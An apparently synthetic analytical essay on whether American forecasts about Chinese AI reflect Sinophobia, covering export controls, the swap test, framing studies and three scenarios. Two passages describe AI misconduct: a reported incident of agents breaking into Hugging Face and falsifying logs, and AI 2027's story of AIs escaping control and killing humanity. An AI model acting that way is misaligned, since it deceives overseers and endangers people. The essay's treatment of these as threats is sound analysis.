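# Sinophobia and Bias in Forecasts of Chinese AI

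## What the forecasts predict and what would make them biased

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on whether Chinese companies will catch up with American ones and what would follow if they did. In the United States, such forecasts have shaped rules on chip exports and arguments over AI safety law. Critics say many of them rest on Sinophobia, which means hostility or prejudice towards China, Chinese people or Chinese culture. Criticism of the Chinese government's conduct is not Sinophobia when evidence supports it. Here, "party-state" means the Chinese Communist Party and the government it controls, as distinct from Chinese firms, researchers and citizens.

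Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if allowed to build "powerful AI first", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article critical of the industry's lobbying.

Amodei has to assume which actor "China" refers to. It could mean the party-state, the army, a company such as Alibaba or the whole population, and these do different things. Companies and workers would do most of the economic surpassing, while the army and the party-state would do the military part. He also has to assume that this actor wants powerful AI, is able to build it and would use it to gain an advantage over the United States. Because he talks of allowing this to happen, he implies that China would get there with something the United States can withhold, chiefly advanced chips. Finally,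 he has to assume that China would overtake the United States because it got to powerful AI first.

One of these assumptions can easily be true while another is false. A very good Chinese model is evidence of capability but almost no evidence of what the party-state intends. If Chinese developers can manage without American chips, withholding the chips is not a remedy, even if the prediction is right. And if AI spreads through economies roughly as electricity did, a lead of a few months may not matter much, whichever country has it. Some forecasters make the last assumption much stronger and expect a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach a decisive AI capability first.

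### The technical terms

Most of the predictions concern either frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work as well as people. Definitions of AGI vary, and the Chinese term, as Transformer points out, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests broad application more than a goal to be reached. In 2026 the Trump administration began calling AI in general "super intelligence", and President Trump wrote that China's leader, Xi Jinping, "seemed to like" the name. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The American name for the two countries' talks is therefore weak evidence that Beijing has joined a race to superintelligence.

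Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model predicts its training data well. For a frontier model, this takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Each answer to a user takes more compute. Governments can block access to chips in a way they cannot block ideas, because chips are physical goods and very few companies can make the best ones.

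Export controls are the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. They began with restrictions on particular firms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats the rules of October 2022 as the decisive shift because they directly targeted the compute behind frontier models. Further restrictions followed in 2023 and 2024. The controls have also cost American business money. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar inventory charge when Washington required licences for the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. Buyers can get around a sales ban by, for example, renting chips located in another country. The US Commerce Department moved against such rentals in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, while Nvidia's second-tier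 H200 remained available to Chinese buyers under licence.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it after release, and a rival in another country can build on it, so a national lead in these models is an unusual kind of advantage.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other's abilities. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, stores the answers, and adjusts the weaker model until it answers in much the same way. Companies routinely distill their own models to get cheaper versions, but doing this with a competitor's model without permission is disputed. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, though an accusation does not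 establish that they did it. Distillation matters for forecasts because it requires a stronger model to learn from. A forecaster who thinks Chinese progress is mostly distillation should therefore expect China to follow closely, but that belief gives no reason to expect it to overtake.

### Timeline

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes an AI development plan with the goal of world leadership by 2030.
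- 2021: The US National Security Commission on AI, under former Google chief Eric Schmidt, calls for tighter controls on chip-making equipment.
- October 2022: The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.
- 20 January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that became a test of predictions about China.
- 25–26 September 2026: The two governments announce an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports from the Chinese side.
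- 16 November 2026: Washington tightens its chip restrictions again.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they agreed that humans must stay involved in military AI decisions; VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.
- 27 November 2026: The date set for the next round of the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

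### Forecasts, scenarios and advocacy

A forecast in the strict sense gives a probability to an event that will clearly have happened, or not, by a stated date. The capability gap is the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on a stated measure. A forecaster might, for example, give a 70% chance that this gap will be under six months at the end of 2027. Anyone can score such a forecast afterwards. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Amodei's warning that China "could" surpass the United States cannot be scored, because it is consistent with either outcome. Bessent's remark of November 2026 that in chips the Chinese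 "are probably many years behind" is closer to a forecast that can be scored, but it does not specify how many years or on what measure.

A target is what a government wants to happen, though people often mistake targets for forecasts. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the State Council's 2017 plan, which aimed to make China the world's "primary" leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. The same plan listed a lack of "high-end chips" as a reason why China lagged.

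Scenarios are stories about the future that their writers mean to be plausible. AI 2027, a detailed account of a US–Chinese race published in 2025, is probably the best known. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. It is therefore unfair to call a scenario refuted because one step failed to occur, or to quote it as if its writers had predicted every step. Bias would show in which possibilities writers choose to describe. If one writer after another casts China as the thief, the scenarios as a group are slanted against China, even though each is possible on its own.

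In advocacy, people use a prediction to support a policy. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website where Californians could read that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Politicians from both American parties talk this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz ("America has to beat China in the AI race") and the Democrat Maria Cantwell ("we want to win against China"). In these remarks, neither politician says how likely China is to win or what winning would mean.

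Many public statements combine predictions with policy recommendations. Amodei, for example, has made a conditional prediction and also called for tighter export controls. His support for controls does not discredit the prediction, because someone who sincerely expects a danger will want a policy against it. But readers have to separate the prediction from the policy argument and ask what evidence would count against it.

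### Bias and the swap test

Bias, for present purposes, is either error that leans in one direction or a standard of evidence that somebody applies to one country only.

One kind of bias is a tendency to err in one direction, which can be measured by averaging a forecaster's errors. Suppose a forecaster estimates the capability gap on three occasions at 24, 18 and 12 months, and the actual gaps are 12, 6 and 9 months. The errors are +12, +12 and +3, so the forecaster overstates China's lag by nine months on average. A forecaster with errors of +12 and −12 would be inaccurate but not biased, because the errors average zero. A tendency to overestimate China would also be bias. One wrong forecast cannot show a tendency, though, and few people have published enough scorable forecasts about Chinese AI to calculate an average.

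A double standard is easier to detect because nobody has to wait for the outcome. To apply the swap test, a reader replaces "China" with another country in a claim and checks whether the same evidence would still seem enough. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) records a remark from the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 that "the Chinese are insisting" that AI developed in China reinforce the core values of the Communist Party. If a foreign politician said that "the Americans are insisting" that AI reinforce the values of whichever party holds the White House, most listeners would ask which Americans. The original remark may well be correct about the party-state, but its wording attributes the party's demand to more than a billion people, many of whom had no say in it.

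The test also applies to inferences, such as concluding that China is pursuing AGI because the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing it. If the head of a French AI company said the same, few people would conclude that France had a national AGI programme. The test can also be applied to American incidents by imagining that they were Chinese. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Reuters reporting that in the summer of 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory, American officials might not have accepted the description "safety exercise".

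A claim that fails the swap test may still be true, because countries differ. The party-state, for example, may have a hold over Chinese companies that the French government lacks over French ones. But a forecaster whose claim fails the test is relying on such a difference and should give evidence for it. The choice of substitute also matters. Replacing China with France changes the form of government too, whereas replacing it with Russia keeps the government authoritarian. Someone who would accept the same evidence against Russia is suspicious of authoritarian governments, perhaps with good reason, so the charge of Sinophobia is much weaker. The charge is stronger if they would accept such evidence only against China.

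### Three charges

Critics of these forecasts tend to conflate three complaints that each need separate evidence: that the forecaster relies on a hostile stereotype, has the facts wrong, or stands to gain.

The simplest source of bias is factual error, which requires no ill will. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) reported China's claim to world leadership by 2030 and cited the amount of training data China had as support. This reasoning left out a large part of the problem, the shortage of good chips, which the 2017 plan had already identified. The paper was not hostile to China, and it argues against thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups and for treating AI as a cooperative project. Critics of the race narrative also make mistakes. Transformer lists model weights among the items covered by the October 2022 controls, but those rules dealt with chips, equipment and technical support,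 and Washington did not issue controls on weights until January 2025.

Showing that a forecast is self-interested requires showing what the forecaster would gain. Nvidia, which sells chips, has argued that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". This self-interest involves no stereotype of Chinese people, and the prediction could still be correct. Self-interest is a reason to check a forecast more carefully, especially when outsiders cannot see the evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the AI lobby with earlier groups that had privileged access to information, stood to gain from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats. Critics have backers too, and Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the research institutes that Transformer says helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy.

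A forecaster relies on a hostile stereotype when their reasons cite a supposed trait of Chinese people or culture in place of evidence. One form is "techno-Orientalism", a term David Morley and Kevin Robins used in 1995 for Western images of East Asia as technologically advanced and threatening. Another is "Yellow Techno-Peril", Kerry McInerney's term for old fears of Chinese domination that reappear in talk of an AI arms race.

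A prejudiced forecast can still be correct. A forecaster with no financial interest in the answer might have predicted in 2023 that a Chinese company would release a strong reasoning model within two years, because the Chinese copy whatever Americans make. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the forecaster would get an excellent score. The reason was still a slur on a whole people and would be a poor guide to the next question. Anyone who believes that the Chinese can only copy will put the chance of an original Chinese advance close to zero, whatever the laboratories in Hangzhou or Beijing are doing.

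## The racial stereotypes that critics find in writing about Chinese AI

Kerry McInerney, who studies race and AI, argues that American writing about the AI race often repeats old stereotypes about Asia. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (*Big Data & Society*, 2024), she finds commentators describing a rivalry between two governments as a conflict between two civilisations, portraying Chinese technology much as an earlier generation portrayed Japanese technology, and treating Chinese people, including those who live in the United States, as extensions of the Chinese state. She studies public language rather than private beliefs, so on her account a writer can repeat a stereotype without disliking anyone.

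### A conflict of civilisations

McInerney traces the civilisational language to Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist who predicted in 1993 that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilisations. Governments can compromise over trade or territory, but Huntington thought civilisational conflicts were harder to settle because they concern what people are, which people cannot change.

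McInerney's clearest example comes from Craig Smith, a journalist who covers AI. Smith wrote in 2019 that China's advantage in AI "might be traced to Confucius". In his view, Chinese people still follow Confucius's teaching of respect for hierarchy and central authority. He thought this led them to let the government collect their data, with "a docility that surprises Western observers", giving it more data for AI.

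Strong police powers, weak courts and a lack of competitive elections would let the Chinese government collect whatever data it liked, even without a Confucian tradition. Taiwan and South Korea share much of the Confucian heritage, and both are democracies with data-protection laws. There is also evidence against the claim that Chinese people are docile. Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak, writing for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, describe a lively public debate in China about facial recognition in residential complexes and mention gig workers who have spoken out about their working conditions. A forecaster who relied on Smith's explanation would have no reason to watch for changes in Chinese law or public opinion.

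In July 2023, Lieutenant General Richard Moore of the US Air Force argued that American military AI would be more ethical than that of rivals because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass". The same reasoning would apply to Russia, a mostly Christian country, yet few American officers would accept its religious heritage as evidence that its military AI will be ethical. Better evidence would be a country's rules for using weapons, and whether courts and journalists can expose violations.

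McInerney also criticises Eric Schmidt, who chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, for saying that AI should follow American values, such as "we don't believe in discrimination". She responds by citing America's history of slavery and the killing of indigenous peoples. Schmidt was comparing an American ideal with Chinese practice, and almost any country would look good in that kind of comparison.

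Some of her other examples are weaker because they don't rely on a supposed trait of a people, as the arguments of Smith and Moore do. She quotes a 2017 Pentagon report which warned that the United States could lose its technological superiority if China had access to the same technologies, but that worry would apply to any military rival. She also objects when Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, compares the automation of warfare to the "arms races" that biologists describe among animals, because she thinks such comparisons risk reviving the idea of biologically distinct races. But Scharre was writing about nations in general.

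### Backward and too advanced

In 1978 the literary scholar Edward Said argued that Western academics had long depicted the East as backward and passive. Japan's success made that picture hard to sustain. In 1995 Morley and Robins coined "techno-Orientalism" to describe a newer fear that Japan "is the future" and would displace the West. McInerney argues that both images survive in writing about China, which some articles portray as technologically primitive and others as alarmingly advanced.

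People can hold both beliefs because each explains a different result. If a Chinese laboratory falls behind, they can blame a culture that they think discourages originality. If it moves ahead, they can credit robotic engineers or ruthless managers, so no result counts against the stereotype. In forecasting, however, the two beliefs produce opposite errors. Suppose half of a group of forecasters think the Chinese can only copy, and so overstate China's lag by six months, while the other half fear an unstoppable China and understate it by six months. The group's average error is zero even though every member relied on a stereotype, so average error alone is a poor way to look for prejudice.

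McInerney's term, Yellow Techno-Peril, combines techno-Orientalism with the much older "Yellow Peril", the fear that Asians would invade or dominate the West. The Yellow Peril was also partly a fear of migrants. A 1971 edition of Webster's dictionary included in its definition the threat to Western living standards from Asian labourers who would work for very low wages.

### Japan in the 1980s and the killing of Vincent Chin

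In the 1980s many Americans blamed Japanese competition for layoffs in the car industry. The Michigan congressman John Dingell spoke of "little yellow men" taking American jobs. In 1982 two autoworkers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death because they blamed him for putting them out of work. McInerney uses his death to show how easily anger at one Asian country's industry turns into violence against anyone who looks Asian.

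Japan is also a good substitute for China in a swap test because it was a democracy and an American ally, so hostility to authoritarian government cannot explain how Americans reacted to it. This supports McInerney's view that race played a part. But Americans were also alarmed when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and that alarm did not depend on a stereotype of Asians. After DeepSeek released R1, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and Columbia Journalism Review observed that much of the press also treated the release as a geopolitical story.

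Americans seem to become alarmed when any serious rival catches up. Race does more to explain who gets hurt, since Chin's attackers picked him out by his appearance.

The predictions of Japanese dominance proved wrong after Japan's asset bubble collapsed in 1991. That is only a weak reason to be careful about similar predictions for China, because China has more than ten times Japan's population and, unlike Japan in the 1980s, is a military rival of the United States.

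### Chinese people as extensions of their state

In 2018 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said Americans should see China as a "whole-of-society" threat. Trump claimed that "almost every student" from China "is a spy". In 2021 three Republican senators introduced the Secure Campus Act, a failed bill to deny Chinese nationals visas for graduate study in science and technology. One of them, Tom Cotton, compared admitting these students to letting Soviet scientists into American laboratories during the Cold War. McInerney sees the same assumption behind the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage.

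The senators' bill would have excluded every Chinese applicant without any evidence about the individual. Supporters could cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires citizens and organisations to assist state intelligence work, which is a reasonable ground for concern about sensitive laboratories. But the law only establishes what the party-state may demand. It doesn't show how many students the state approaches or how many comply.

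More recently, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the "existential threat" from AI with two Chinese scholars. Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that allies of the American technology industry criticised him for it. Anyone who objected because the scholars were Chinese was treating them as representatives of their government. An objection to particular ties with the party-state would be different, but the critic would have to name them.

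The AI Now Institute had made a similar complaint in May 2021, when it began a series of essays on how people talk about Chinese technology. In the introduction, Whittaker and colleagues called the dominant accounts "often Sinophobic, nationalistic, and self-contradictory". They objected that these accounts treat China as a single actor and leave out Chinese people who resist abuses of technology. They also criticised talk of "clean networks" free of Chinese products, which implies that Chinese technology is dirty, and talk of a "values war" between the US and China, which implies that other countries have no values of their own.

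Alexandria Williams, a journalist who had worked for a Chinese technology company before reporting from Kenya, wrote the series' first essay, which the AI Now Institute listed as *Some Myths Versus Realities of Africa-China Tech Narratives*. The editors planned other essays questioning the belief that countries that buy Chinese technology also import China's system of government. People who believe this tend to forget that the buyers have their own laws, politics and purposes.

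AI Now also has a stake in the argument, because it campaigns for the kind of regulation that opponents say would help China. Its claims deserve as much scrutiny as a chip company's.

### How common the stereotypes are

McInerney collected her material in 2022 and 2023 while a research fellow for AI Now. She set up daily Google alerts for eight phrases, such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", skimmed the headlines, and selected relevant articles, mainly from American media. She then read them closely for racial and civilisational language. Some of her main examples, including Smith's, come from 2019, before the alerts began.

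This method can be used to find a stereotype and explain how it works, but it cannot show how common the stereotype is, because a search for "arms race" returns articles about an arms race. McInerney did not collect a matching set of articles about Russia, so she cannot say whether American writers treat China differently from other rivals. She also did not check whether writers who used the stereotypes made worse predictions than those who did not.

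*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched 7.9 million articles that American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. Of the 125,567 that mentioned AI, only 1,702, or about 1.4%, described AI development as a competition. The study identified these by searching for words such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry" very close to a mention of AI.

That percentage is probably too low as a guide to journalism. More than a third of the AI articles came from two press-release services, PR Newswire and PRWeb. *The New York Times* described AI as a competition 105 times, or in roughly 3% of its AI articles. The search also missed some articles. The researchers checked 250 and found six unflagged ones that used one of the study's four themes (competition, killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush). If that rate held throughout, the number of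 articles on these themes would be almost double the 3,207 that the search found.

In other ways the study overstates how much writing there was about a race with China, because it counted business rivalry as competition. The organisation that appeared most often in the competition articles was Google. The study did not look for racial stereotypes, which an article can avoid while still describing a race with China. It also ends in 2020, before McInerney began collecting her material. It does help test her claim that talk of an arms race escalated after 2017. The number of articles about competition was highest in 2020, but their share of all AI articles had peaked in 2015, so Americans were reading more about an AI race largely because coverage of AI had grown.

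*Divided Frames, Rival Others* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, compares 5,396 articles about China with 7,009 about Russia published in *The New York Times* from 2020 to 2024. Coverage of Russia concentrated on war and the country's leader, while coverage of China ranged over markets, technology, government and American domestic politics. In the thesis's statistical model, technology competition predicted hostile judgements more strongly than military or territorial conflict did.

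This gives McInerney some support. If articles about Russia name its leader while articles about China discuss "China", readers may find it easier to separate Russians from their government than Chinese people from theirs. But Russia was fighting a war in Ukraine for much of the period, and China trades far more with the United States than Russia does, which also help explain the difference. A hostile judgement may also be justified. The thesis covers foreign news in general, not just AI.

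*A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compared 3,055 articles from *The Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper that the Chinese company Alibaba bought in 2016. The American newspaper was more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong newspaper presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. A negative article about Chinese AI in *The Washington Post* may therefore reflect the newspaper's attitude to AI more than its attitude to China. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare the newspaper's coverage of similar Chinese and American products.

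None of these studies tested whether stereotypes make predictions less accurate. Someone could test this by collecting dated forecasts about Chinese AI, marking those that give culture as a reason, and comparing their accuracy with that of the rest.

### Confucius or the layoffs of the 1990s

Surveys consistently find that the Chinese public is optimistic about AI, and some analysts expect this optimism to help China adopt it faster. An essay in the magazine Asterisk cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Someone who agreed with Smith might say that Confucian culture teaches people to welcome whatever the authorities promote.

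Survey answers from other countries make this unlikely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* groups China with Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore as the countries most optimistic about AI, and AI News puts optimism above 80% for all five. Malaysia and Indonesia are mostly Muslim, and Thailand is mostly Buddhist. In polling reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, Ipsos also found that Latin Americans are more positive about AI than Europeans and North Americans.

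The *Asterisk* essay explains Chinese optimism through recent history. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs in China. Many had depended on their employer for housing, medical care and schooling as well as wages. The layoffs were concentrated in the industrial northeast, while the Pearl River Delta in the south was booming. Many people concluded that those who failed had not tried hard enough to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards every new opportunity because they fear there will not be another.

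In 2023 more than 250,000 people in China paid for basic courses on AI. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones, although the government had repeatedly warned that it was insecure. This behavior does not fit the stereotype of docile citizens following a national plan. The essay argues that some of these people may call AI beneficial mainly because they are afraid of being left behind, and that the usual survey questions cannot distinguish this fear from enthusiasm.

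The layoffs are a better explanation than Confucianism, but they have a similar weakness. Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore did not have China's state-sector layoffs, yet their people are about as optimistic. Rapidly rising living standards, which the essay also mentions, would fit more of these countries. The mixture of hope and fear is not especially Chinese either. Across all the countries in the 2026 index, 59% of respondents said AI products offered more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said the products made them nervous, so at least 11% said both.

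Researchers could test the historical explanation by comparing regions and age groups within China. If the layoffs still matter, older people in the northeast should answer differently from people of the same age in the Pearl River Delta. The Confucian explanation gives no reason to expect a difference.

### Whether the charge protects the party-state

The main objection to this criticism is that accusations of Sinophobia can shield the party-state from scrutiny. Chinese state media use similar arguments. In November 2025 the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) criticised David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, for fitting DeepSeek into a "threat" narrative, though it acknowledged that he had recognised the company's innovation. It said such claims rest more on "strategic interpretation" than on evidence. That may be fair in a particular case, but a state broadcaster is not free to demand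 the same standard of evidence from its own government, and it has an interest in making foreign criticism look prejudiced.

Scholars feel this pressure too. In an interview about a book on digital governance in China, Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press noted its authors' concern that research on the country was splitting into "panda huggers" and "dragon slayers". Researchers who expect to be labeled this way may leave out findings that would help the side they oppose.

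The objection matters most for criticism like that of Fergus Ryan, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. In *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview with the civil-society group CIVICUS published by Inter Press Service, he discusses how the Chinese government uses AI for censorship and surveillance. Ryan accuses the state, and the people it harms are mostly Chinese. Calling his criticism Sinophobic would confuse the government with its population, which is the mistake McInerney criticises.

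McInerney calls it "important and necessary" to criticise other countries' AI policies, and her main example is the Chinese government's documented violence against Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang. She wants critics to explain that violence by political and economic incentives and racial ideologies rather than by an inherent cultural difference. In an earlier essay for the AI Now Institute, she described concerns about Chinese state surveillance as "urgent and necessary". Whittaker and colleagues also want to hold both Chinese and American actors accountable, and think that arguing over which country is worse distracts from the abuses.

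The objection is stronger against some of McInerney's looser examples. The National Security Commission on AI wrote in 2021 that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans", and she treats this as a continuation of the Yellow Peril. But the sentence mentions no trait of Chinese people. If it counts as a racial stereotype, then so does a well-supported warning about the Chinese army, and the party-state could dismiss both as racial stereotypes.

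McInerney could reply that a long history shapes how audiences hear such warnings, and that Chin's attackers did not distinguish between a Japanese company and a Chinese American. That is a good reason for officials to name the institution they mean and make clear that they are not accusing Chinese people in general, but not a reason to withhold the warning.

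## How three well-known scenarios portray China

Three of the best-known scenarios about AI and China name the Chinese Communist Party as the danger, and their main arguments do not rely on claims about Chinese culture. In that respect they are more careful than much of the writing McInerney collected. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave his view of China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars at the time for an investment fund based on the same thesis. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's millions of readers included US Vice President Vance. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May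 2026) describes one future in which the United States tightens its restrictions on China and another in which it does not.

| | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts for China | The party, once it "wakes up" | The general secretary, party hawks and doves, spies, DeepCent | The party, the army, and companies under party control |
| What they want | Unknown, but probably an all-out AGI effort | Strong manufacturing at first, then to catch up, then a treaty | Leadership in AI, control at home, military advantage |
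| How they gain capability | Building data centres and chips; stealing algorithms or weights | Smuggled, older and domestic chips; merging laboratories; stealing weights | Talent, smuggled chips, data centres abroad, distillation |
| Chinese people with reasons or disagreements | None | Hawks, doves, safety researchers, reluctant companies, coerced spies | Executives short of chips, safety researchers, officials who call export controls futile |
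| The American side | Careless about security, but likely to use a lead well | Divided, ambitious and often reckless | Inventive and democratic; its main failing would be inaction |

### Aschenbrenner's sleeping rival

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms", although many Americans thought export controls had put it out of contention. To support the claim about outbuilding, he pointed out that Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B was two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip for the money. He also thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity over the previous decade as the United States had in total.

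Theft matters to his argument because he expected Western laboratories to stay well ahead in algorithms. He thought this lead might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, and that poor security would let China steal it. In a footnote, he argues that Chinese engineers could already manage large training runs and that someone could explain a stolen recipe to them in an hour. But the important new ideas in his account still come from the West.

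Aschenbrenner admits that he does "not know the intentions of the CCP", then lists the party's record, including the camps in Xinjiang, the crushing of Hong Kong and its threats against Taiwan. This record is good evidence of how the party-state treats people it rules or claims to rule, but weaker evidence that it would attempt world conquest, one of the dangers he raises. He also mixes a forecast with a planning assumption. He expects the party to notice AGI, but writes that Americans should "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort. Preparing for such an effort can be sensible even if the chance of it is only one in five, and he doesn't say how likely he thinks it is.

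*Situational Awareness* describes Google and the US government, as well as the Chinese Communist Party, as waking up, so the phrase is not a slur. But it leaves little room for Chinese officials who understand AGI and would rather spend the money on something else, because a reader can explain any decision not to race by saying that the party is still asleep. *AI 2027* also has a chapter called "China Wakes Up", but it at least explains that China's leader waited because he prefers factories and distrusts software companies.

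### A divided Beijing in *AI 2027*

In AI 2027, China's general secretary gives in to party hawks in mid-2026 and begins to nationalise Chinese AI research. DeepCent, a Chinese company, is about six months behind its American rival OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. In February 2027, Chinese spies copy the weights of OpenBrain's best model in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage. By August, China is still behind. Hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, and even the doves suggest trying harder to steal the weights again.

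Later in the story, the Chinese leaders become more cautious than the Americans. They want an arms control treaty, but American diplomats are not interested. Chinese safety researchers then frighten the general secretary with evidence that the AIs may be escaping human control, and he offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the American president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. AIs from both countries go on to conspire against humanity and kill almost everyone.

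In the alternative ending, an American committee votes to slow down. The Americans are not heroes in this ending either. *AI 2027* describes some of the officials and executives in charge of the project as fantasising about taking over the world, and holding back partly because they fear betrayal by their allies or the AIs. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it cannot achieve this.

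Neither side has named characters, but readers learn much more about the Americans. The scenario follows a safety team, a whistleblower and a committee that splits six to four, while it gives the arguments in Beijing a sentence or two each. This may simply reflect what the authors know, since one of them worked at OpenAI.

The notes to *AI 2027* contain some of the most careful writing about Chinese people in any of the three scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the spies are often coerced, for example because they have families in China, and that the last spy left in OpenBrain is not a Chinese national. They also expect some Chinese companies to resist giving all their computing power to the national project. Much of this is missing from their short version of the scenario, in which "China knows" that it is falling behind and "China steals the model weights".

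### What Anthropic's 12 to 24 months refers to

Anthropic's paper presents a 12-to-24-month lead for American models as a future that Anthropic hopes for, though some accounts of the paper describe it as the current lead. Anthropic writes that if the United States and its allies act now, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead", and the same figure appears in its favourable scenario for 2028. It estimates that American systems were "at least several months ahead" in May 2026 and calls such estimates uncertain.

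In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are "only a few months behind" in 2028. Anthropic estimates a similar gap in 2026, so the scenario it warns against looks much like the present, but with far more powerful AI and wider use of Chinese systems. The introduction makes this future sound worse by describing Chinese companies "even overtaking America", which does not happen in the scenario.

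Anthropic also describes only two of four obvious possibilities. In one, Washington tightens its controls and the gap widens. In the other, the controls are looser and the gap stays small. Anthropic leaves out the two scenarios that would count against its policy, in which China keeps up despite tighter controls or falls behind without them. It does argue briefly that China is unlikely to catch up in chips or to make up for the shortage with better algorithms. But readers who remember only the two scenarios will probably conclude that the controls decide the outcome.

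Anthropic writes that Chinese laboratories have "world-class talent" and does not repeat the old claim that Chinese engineers cannot innovate. In its account, these laboratories stay close to their American rivals through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. It portrays the Americans as innovators whose worst mistake would be to leave loopholes open. Neither scenario includes an American government or company that abuses AI, although such abuse is central to one ending of *AI 2027*. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it wants to restrict.

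### Three passages under the swap test

Aschenbrenner imagines that superintelligence could help create biological weapons that "target specific ethnic groups, e.g. anybody but Han Chinese", but he gives no evidence that the Chinese government wants to kill everyone who is not Han. If he had written "anybody but ethnic Russians", an editor would probably have asked for evidence that the Kremlin wanted to kill everyone else. The Chinese government's treatment of the Uyghurs is evidence of severe ethnic repression, but not of a plan to murder most of humanity, and such a weapon would kill millions of China's own citizens. The phrase also shifts from a government to an ethnic group, which he mostly avoids elsewhere. It is an aside in a long list of possible weapons, and his argument does not depend on it.

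In *AI 2027*, the people who know about OpenBrain's secret model include "the legions of CCP spies who have infiltrated OpenBrain for years". *AI 2027* also includes a kind of swap test, because Russia tries to steal the model too and fails only because it waited too long and spent too little on infiltration. The story treats spying as something rival governments do, and most readers would accept the same claim about Moscow. The word "legions" is harder to defend, because the scenario's own notes list "several spies" in the project, alongside about 250 American researchers and officials.

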